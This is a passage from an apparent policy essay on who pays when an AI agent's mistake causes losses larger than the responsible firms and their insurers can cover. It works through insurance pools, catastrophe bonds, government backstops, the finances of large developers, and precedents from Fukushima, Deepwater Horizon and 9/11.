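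Afroze would create separate pools for AI used in finance, health care and human resources, and require vendors and deployers above a certain size to join. A pool might pay claims of up to $50 million itself. All the pools would share the next $450 million, and reinsurers would cover losses above that. Victims would not have to prove fault, and the pool could later recover its money from a negligent member.

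One ship's accident rarely causes another's, but a bank, a hospital and a recruitment agency may all rely on the same AI model. If that model failed, the pools could all face claims at once, so sharing losses between them would not help much.

A mutual of developers has less of this problem, since a flaw in one company's model need not affect its rivals' models. But it would have few members. With ten equal members, the one at fault for a large loss would pass 90% of the cost to the other nine. This weakens Afroze's suggestion that mutual clubs avoid moral hazard because every member pays for a large loss. The member at fault should have to use up its own money and insurance before the others contribute anything.

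### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds could provide another layer. Investors hand over the full amount in advance, so the money, unlike a retrospective premium, would still be there after a crash in AI shares. Raising the full amount in advance also makes the bonds expensive. Trout and colleagues report that they supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover.

Some supporters think regulators could also use bond prices to estimate how dangerous AI is, because investors who expected a disaster would demand a higher return. But investors also want a return for taking the risk, on top of the loss they expect. In the catastrophe markets described earlier, prices ranged from 1.4 to 9.1 times the expected loss. If an AI bond paid 6 percentage points a year more than a safe investment and investors stood to lose everything in a disaster, the yearly chance of one could be anywhere from 0.7%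 to 4.3%.

Comparisons between developers might be more useful. If two developers sold bonds on identical terms and one had to pay three times as much as the other, investors would probably consider the one paying more about three times as likely to cause a disaster. It would also be worth investigating if the price changed suddenly after a developer released a new model.

Trout and colleagues doubt that investors could judge the risk well, because developers know much more about their models than outsiders do. Somebody would have to examine the models before investors could sensibly price the bonds, so the bonds cannot replace audits and tests. Their prices would also not reflect the risk of human extinction, since investors have no reason to charge for a disaster that nobody would survive.

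### Is there already a promise?

Trout and colleagues argue that the government insures AI catastrophes whether it wants to or not, because it cannot credibly promise to let critical industries collapse or to refuse the public emergency help. AI companies may be especially hard to abandon, since the largest ones account for roughly three-quarters of the S&P 500's return since ChatGPT's launch. If developers already expect a free rescue, a formal backstop would at least let the government charge for coverage and set conditions.

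This argument strongly supports public relief for victims, but gives weaker support for rescuing the companies. The government could compensate victims and let the developer go bankrupt. The developer would have the same incentives as any other judgment-proof company, and its shareholders would lose their investment. Public relief makes the developer more reckless only if it expects the government to protect it too. A formal scheme that caps liability, as the nuclear one does, guarantees that protection.

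Suppose a developer that can afford to pay $40 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. A safeguard that costs $15 million a year would halve the chance, which would save society $50 million. The law could leave the developer fully liable, or make it pay the first $16 billion and have the government pay the rest:

| Arrangement | Developer's expected yearly cost without the safeguard | Saving from the safeguard | Does it buy the safeguard? |
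|---|---|---|---|
| No backstop | $40 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Free backstop | $16 million | $8 million | No |
| Backstop with a fixed fee of $84 million | $100 million | $8 million | No |
| Backstop with a fee that follows the risk | $100 million | $50 million | Yes |

A free backstop would therefore make this developer less careful. A fixed fee would end the subsidy and might discourage the riskiest projects, but only a fee that fell when the developer reduced its risk would encourage it to make its models safer.

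By contrast, a developer that can afford to pay only $5 billion would not buy the safeguard even without a backstop, because the safeguard would save it only $2.5 million a year. A free backstop would hardly change this developer's behaviour, but a fee that rose and fell with its risk would greatly improve it. The case for formally promising a backstop is therefore stronger for small developers, since the promise is more likely to encourage recklessness in rich ones.

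### What developers should give in return

The fee should at least cover the government's expected loss, which is $84 million a year in the example. Private investors would charge far more, about $6.7 billion a year for putting $84 billion at risk, at the 8% return used in the earlier pricing examples. The government does not need to keep $84 billion in reserve because it can borrow after a disaster. But taxpayers would still be taking a risk, especially since an AI catastrophe could cause a recession and reduce tax revenue just when the government had to pay. A fee of $84 million would therefore include some subsidy.

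Since any fee would depend on uncertain estimates, the government could start with a cautious fee and lower it for developers that gave independent testers more access and showed that their safeguards worked. It could also use its own classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Trout and colleagues suggest sharing summary scores from these tests with insurers, which could not produce the scores themselves.

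Developers should also have to meet security standards and disclose serious incidents, both of which Trout and colleagues list as possible conditions. Two further conditions would answer most of the objection that a backstop subsidises a rich industry. Public money should cover only losses above the developers' own layers, which could be much larger than $16 billion. The government should also pay victims without releasing the developer from its debt, so that taxpayers could be repaid from whatever the company still owned. Shareholders would then lose their investment before taxpayers lost anything. Developers would not get the liability cap that they might most want from the scheme, but they would still benefit from a more stable insurance market.

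Congress would need to set these terms at the start. When the House Financial Services Committee considered the terrorism scheme in January 2026, Representative John Rose proposed cutting the federal share of losses from 80% to 70% and studying an annual fee for insurers. The committee rejected the amendment 49 to 2. Insurers have had this federal backstop for 24 years without paying for it in advance, and AI developers would probably defend a free backstop just as successfully once they had one.

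## Who pays when the loss exceeds the money set aside?

When an AI agent causes more harm than the responsible companies and their insurers can pay for, the victims bear the rest, unless taxpayers or the victims' own insurers help. Liability and insurance rules can make this uncovered loss much smaller, but if the accident is large enough, only an unlimited government guarantee would eliminate it.

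### A $20 billion accident

Suppose a deployer has $500 million of assets and $50 million of liability insurance, which makes it ten times as rich as the firm in the earlier examples. It sells an agent that manages computer networks. The agent makes a mistake that shuts down systems at thousands of organisations that have never dealt with the company, and they lose $20 billion. The table shows who would pay under four rules:

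| Rule | Deployer | Liability insurers | Developers | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the deployer is liable | $500 million | $50 million | $5 million | $19.4 billion (97%) |
| The developer is strictly liable too | $500 million | $50 million | $10 billion | $9.45 billion (47%) |
| The deployer must hold $1 billion of cover | $500 million | $1 billion | $5 million | $18.5 billion (92%) |
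| An insurance layer and an industry pool | Nothing | $500 million | $13 billion | $6.5 billion (33%) |

If only the deployer is liable, a contract caps what it can recover from the developer at $5 million. Under the strict liability rule, the developer is assumed to have $10 billion that victims can collect. The amounts for the pool are Trout and colleagues' approximate figures for American nuclear plants. This also assumes that only developers are legally liable. The state would pay the last $6.5 billion only if it had promised to.

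All four results are optimistic. They assume that victims prove their case, the law compensates every kind of loss, and the deployer's assets sell for their full value. They also exclude legal costs. In a survey that Shavell cites, victims received only 42% of what defendants paid. At that rate, they would receive $233 million of the $555 million available when only the deployer is liable.

The results also depend on the size of the loss. Compulsory cover of $1 billion makes little difference to a $20 billion loss, but it would close the $945 million shortfall that victims would face after a $1.5 billion one. Under strict liability, the amount victims recover depends on how much money the model's developer has. After a $20 billion loss, they would still be about $19.3 billion short if the developer had only $200 million, but they could recover everything if it had $20 billion. The pool pays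 the same amount whoever caused the accident, but most of the money comes from companies that did nothing wrong.

Insurers and taxpayers might bear part of the victims' $19.4 billion loss. If the victims' own policies covered a quarter of it, their insurers would pay about $4.9 billion and probably raise premiums afterwards. An insurer that pays a claim usually takes over the customer's right to sue, so it might compete with victims for the deployer's money. Taxpayers would contribute even if Congress did nothing, because profitable American businesses can generally deduct uninsured losses from their taxable income. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, deductions for the other $14.6 billion could cost the government up to $3.1 billion.

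### What happened after real disasters

Before the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, Japan held nuclear operators strictly liable for damage, without a cap. But the law required the plant's operator, TEPCO, to arrange only ¥120 billion (about $1.5 billion) of cover for the site. Compensation and clean-up have since cost more than ¥10 trillion, over 80 times as much. Private nuclear insurance excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so the government paid even the first ¥120 billion.

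TEPCO could not pay the rest, and the government chose not to let it go bankrupt. A new state-backed body gave TEPCO the money to compensate victims, and TEPCO and other nuclear companies are repaying it over decades. The state took control of TEPCO in 2012. Since 2020, charges for using the electricity grid have covered part of the cost, so customers of companies that never owned a reactor are paying too.

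Evacuated households began to receive a first payment of ¥1 million about six weeks after the accident. But the full claim form was about 60 pages long, and some lawsuits lasted more than a decade. TEPCO initially offered much less to people who lived near the evacuation zones but outside them. Most adults there were offered ¥80,000, or about $1,000, even if they had left their homes out of fear of radiation. In 2022, Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable to evacuees.

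Most victims of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill did better, mainly because BP was rich. Federal law capped its liability for economic damage at $75 million, but BP waived the cap under political pressure. Within two months of the spill, it agreed to put $20 billion into a trust. A claims office opened that August and paid more than $6 billion to some 220,000 people and businesses in about 18 months. The federal and state governments had to wait longer, and BP is paying their $20.8 billion settlement over as many as 18 years.

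BP has put its total costs from the Deepwater Horizon oil spill at more than $65 billion. It could afford this because it had earned more than $16 billion the year before the spill and had oilfields to sell. Its shareholders bore most of the cost, and the share price more than halved in about ten weeks. Taxpayers also contributed, since BP recorded a tax saving of about $10 billion on its first $32 billion of charges.

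The explosion killed 11 workers, and many people later sued over illnesses they blamed on the oil or the clean-up chemicals. Courts dismissed nearly all of these individual lawsuits, mostly because the plaintiffs could not prove what had made them ill. Victims of an AI accident could have similar trouble proving what harmed them if its effects were slow to appear.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American taxpayers compensated the injured and bereaved directly. Congress created a fund 11 days later, partly to protect the airlines from lawsuits. Applicants did not have to prove that an airline had been careless, but they gave up the right to sue the airlines. By June 2004, the fund had paid about $7 billion to the families of 2,880 people who died and to 2,680 people who were injured. The families received about $2 million on average.

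The fund paid only part of the compensation for the 9/11 attacks. *Compensation for Losses from the 9/11 Attacks* (2004), by Lloyd Dixon and Rachel Kaganoff Stern of the RAND Corporation, counted $38.1 billion in payments from all sources. Insurers paid 51%, governments 42% and charities 7%. Businesses received more than 60% of the money.

The original September 11th Victim Compensation Fund closed before many rescue workers and local residents became ill from the dust. Congress reopened it in 2011, but with a fixed budget. By February 2019 the money was running out, and the fund cut awards by 50% for pending claims and 70% for later ones. Congress removed the limit that July. A fund for AI victims with a fixed budget could also run short if, for instance, people discovered years later that criminals had used their stolen data.

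### Could the large developers pay?

Victims of an AI disaster would be fortunate if the company responsible were as able to pay as BP. Anthropic might be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) puts its cash and short-term investments at about $132 billion at the end of September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that it sold shares to the public in November, which was expected to raise another $79.4 billion. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) adds a private sale of $26 billion to companies including Google and Amazon. The total is about $237 billion, minus whatever Anthropic has spent since September. The $20 billion accident would use up less than a tenth of that.

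But Anthropic has already committed to spend about $895 billion, far more than it has. Almost all of this is for computing, and about $70 billion is due within 12 months. According to thezvi, about $450 billion is for cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Its ordinary business is not yet reliably profitable either. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports a return to an operating loss, of $567 million, on quarterly revenue of $17 billion.

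The company's net loss of about $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 is a poor measure of its ability to pay damages. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) explains that most of the loss came from changes in the accounting value of notes that investors can convert into shares. These changes did not use cash.

A disaster could also reduce a developer's income just when it needed money for damages. BP could keep selling oil after the spill, but customers might stop using an agent they no longer trusted. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth could therefore increase the risk of default. Shetti and Basil's *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit* reports that some of the company's suppliers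 also depend on outside finance. If lenders became unwilling to fund those suppliers after an accident, Anthropic might not receive all the computing power it had ordered.

Anthropic warns in its filing that a serious incident involving any advanced AI, including another company's, could damage its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A single incident might therefore leave all the contributors to the $13 billion pool short of money at once.

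If a developer went bankrupt, American law would generally rank accident victims alongside suppliers and other unsecured creditors, behind lenders who hold collateral. Suppose a developer has $50 billion left and owes victims $100 billion, while suppliers claim another $400 billion for broken contracts. Everyone receives ten cents per dollar, so the victims get $10 billion. If the law put victims first, they would get the whole $50 billion. Suppliers and lenders would then have a good reason to ask how safe the developer's models were before doing business with it.

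OpenAI's finances are harder to judge because it has filed its accounts with regulators only confidentially. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 and earned $13 billion in revenue. *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) puts the year's loss at $8 billion, excluding restructuring charges and other non-cash items, and reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026.

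OpenAI's sales have since grown quickly, reaching a yearly rate of $50 billion by October, according to a source quoted in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). But ITWeb's *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question* (2026) cites reports of $600 billion in data centre commitments by 2030. OpenAI could probably pay for a $20 billion accident today, but it is doubtful whether it could pay for a $100 billion one.

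Insurers that specialise in AI told the Wall Street Journal, in a story carried by Hindustan Times, that the biggest AI companies are already accumulating potential liabilities of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers have an interest in high estimates because they sell the cover. Even so, a developer might have to pay for a disaster with money it also needed for copyright cases and lawsuits over chatbots.

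### Who pays before anything goes wrong?

Most deployers will never cause a disaster, but insurance rules affect all of them. Suppose a law requires cover that costs a deployer $1 million a year, and the deployer has 1,000 customers. If its competitors face the same cost, it can raise its price by about $1,000 a year for each customer. If a foreign rival escapes the requirement, the deployer may have to keep its price down, in which case its shareholders will bear the cost.

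Strangers were already bearing much of this expense as the expected harm that a fair premium covers. Compulsory insurance shifts that cost to the people who sell and use the agent. The only new costs are the risk load and the insurer's expenses, though these can make up most of the premium when failures share one cause.

Small deployers are likely to suffer most from AI exclusions. CSIS points out that business customers routinely refuse to use suppliers that cannot prove they are insured. A small company whose policy excludes AI could therefore lose contracts to a large rival that can promise to pay from its own funds. Developers' liability caps make this worse because they leave deployers with more of the risk. CSIS expects deployers to pass some of it on to consumers.

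Careful firms can also lose business to careless ones. Take two deployers like the $50 million firm in the earlier examples, each with 1,000 customers. The careful one buys the $400,000 check and full insurance at a fair premium of $1 million, so it has to charge each customer $1,400 a year more. Customers who cannot tell the two apart will choose the cheaper one. Catalini and colleagues warn that reckless companies could drive out safe ones in this way, and want liability rules that prevent it.

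The careless firm leaves strangers with the extra risk and has about a 99% chance of going ten years without an accident. Most of what it saves goes to customers as lower prices if competition is strong, or to shareholders as profit if competition is weak. Managers may earn bigger bonuses and leave before an accident happens. The developer and its cloud suppliers also gain, because customers buy more computing when agents are cheaper. Few of those who gain would have to return the money after a disaster.

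Even the shareholders who lose money may not be the ones who gained. In Anthropic's public offering, existing shareholders sold about 24 million shares at $83 each, for roughly $2 billion. They will keep that money whatever the company's models do, while any damages the company pays will reduce the value of shares that now belong to someone else, perhaps a pension fund.

### Losses beyond the claims

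The $20 billion in the example includes only direct losses, but a disaster can also reduce spending and investment by people it didn't directly harm. Trout and colleagues think that $100 billion of direct damage could lead to several trillion dollars of lost American output if insurers withdrew cover, companies stopped adopting AI and investors pulled out of the industry.

Their own figures for the 2001 attacks suggest a much smaller effect, because the total loss of about $150 billion was 2.7 times the direct damage. At that ratio, $100 billion of direct damage would lead to a total loss of about $270 billion, while a total loss of $3 trillion would require a ratio of 30.

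The larger estimate draws on two hypothetical cyber disasters that the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies modelled in 2014 and 2015. The 2015 scenario, produced with Lloyd's of London, describes a cyberattack that blacks out the north-eastern United States. It costs the US economy $243 billion, and more than $1 trillion only in the most extreme version. In the 2014 scenario, sabotaged database software gives companies wrong results for a long time before anyone notices, which is closer to what a faulty AI model might do. That scenario costs the world economy between $4.5 trillion and $15 trillion.

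A better argument for a large number starts from investment in AI. Trout and colleagues cite a projection that technology companies will spend about $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure. If a disaster halved that spending for five years, investment would fall by $1 trillion in total. Output would probably fall by less, because companies import much of the equipment and investors would put some of the money elsewhere. A loss approaching $1 trillion is therefore conceivable, but several trillion looks like an extreme case.

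AIUC, the insurance company that led the study, benefits when companies and governments fear an uninsured disaster. It has the same interest in its estimate that a poor insurance market could cost the United States $200 billion of output over a decade by slowing the adoption of AI. AIUC started from an International Monetary Fund forecast that AI could raise output by up to 5.4%. Without access to the full model, it changed a score for how well prepared the country is and assumed that the gain would change in proportion. AIUC thus attributes about a tenth of AI's expected benefit to insurance, but its calculation offers little evidence that the true share is that high.

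Even at the smaller ratio from 2001, the $20 billion accident would cost the economy about $54 billion. The extra $34 billion would fall on others, such as workers who lost their jobs and shops that lost customers, and the law compensates very few of these losses. The insurance layer and industry pool, which cover two thirds of the direct loss, would cover only a quarter of the total.

### What would be fair?

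People disagree about who should pay partly because they start from different principles of fairness:

| Principle | Who should pay for the $20 billion accident | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The polluter pays | The deployer and developer, up to everything they own | They may run out of money |
| Those who benefit pay | Everyone who sells or uses agents | Careful companies pay for careless ones |
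| The cheapest preventer pays | Whoever could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost | That may be a victim |
| Society shares the loss | Taxpayers | Companies have less reason to take care |

The idea that polluters should pay is the most intuitive, and it supports strict liability. It is harder to apply when several parties contributed to an accident. The deployer chose what the network agent was allowed to do, but the developer trained the model that made the mistake, and customers paid for a service they knew was cheap. The principle also does not determine who should cover the $9.45 billion left after both companies have paid what they can.

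A levy on AI use would make the people who benefit pay. At recent rates, Anthropic and OpenAI have combined revenue of about $118 billion a year, so a 1% levy on it would raise roughly $1.2 billion a year. The levy would take about five and a half years to cover the $6.5 billion left over after the industry pool, and 17 years to cover the full $20 billion. But unless the levy varied with risk, a hospital that checked every action of its agents would pay the same rate as a company that checked nothing.

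The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose 4,000 organisations could have protected themselves from the network agent with backup systems costing $5,000 each, or $20 million in total, while the deployer could have prevented the accident by paying someone $400,000 to approve major changes. Under Calabresi's principle, the deployer should pay. But if each organisation only had to switch on a free backup, the victims could be left to bear the loss. This is a good way to prevent accidents, but it can seem harsh to a small business that did not know about the danger.

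Spreading the loss across taxpayers is the fastest way to help victims, as the 2001 fund showed, but it can be arbitrary. The families of people killed in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing received no comparable federal award, although their losses were just as great. A government that compensated victims of an AI agent as generously as the 2001 fund did would have to explain why victims of a gas explosion deserved less.

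These principles conflict less if taxpayers pay victims first and recover the money later, as in the backstop conditions described earlier. The responsible companies would repay what they can, and a levy on the industry would cover the rest. Japan did something similar after Fukushima, but it spared the banks that had lent to TEPCO from the losses a bankruptcy would have caused. An AI scheme should make both shareholders and lenders bear losses before AI users or taxpayers do.

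### Deaths and harm abroad

When there is too little money, someone has to decide which victims are paid first. Suppose the $20 billion accident also shut down hospital equipment and killed 500 people, and those deaths account for $5 billion of the loss, at $10 million each. If only the deployer is liable and every victim receives the same percentage of their loss, each family receives $277,500. If the law puts death claims ahead of business losses, each family receives $1.1 million and the businesses receive nothing. Putting deaths first seems right, since businesses can often insure against lost income, but ordinary bankruptcy rules do not do this.

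Damages also vary from one victim to another. The 2001 fund based its awards partly on lost earnings, so a banker's family could receive several times as much as a dishwasher's. Kenneth Feinberg, who ran it, later argued that any future fund should pay every family the same amount. Equal payments would also be quicker to calculate, which could matter a great deal if an accident killed thousands of people.

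Victims in other countries may receive nothing. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, American courts rejected claims by three Mexican states because under Mexican law the states did not own the waters and wildlife in question. AI agents can cause harm across borders much more easily than an oil well. If $6 billion of the $20 billion loss fell on people abroad, and the $13.5 billion from the insurance layer and industry pool went only to Americans, it would cover 96% of the domestic loss and none of the foreign loss.

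Foreign victims could try to sue, but they would need lawyers in the deployer's country or a judgment that its courts would enforce. For nuclear accidents, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which took effect in 2015, partly solves this problem. Member countries contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident and reserve half of it for victims outside the country where the accident happened. Governments have not agreed on an equivalent for AI agents.
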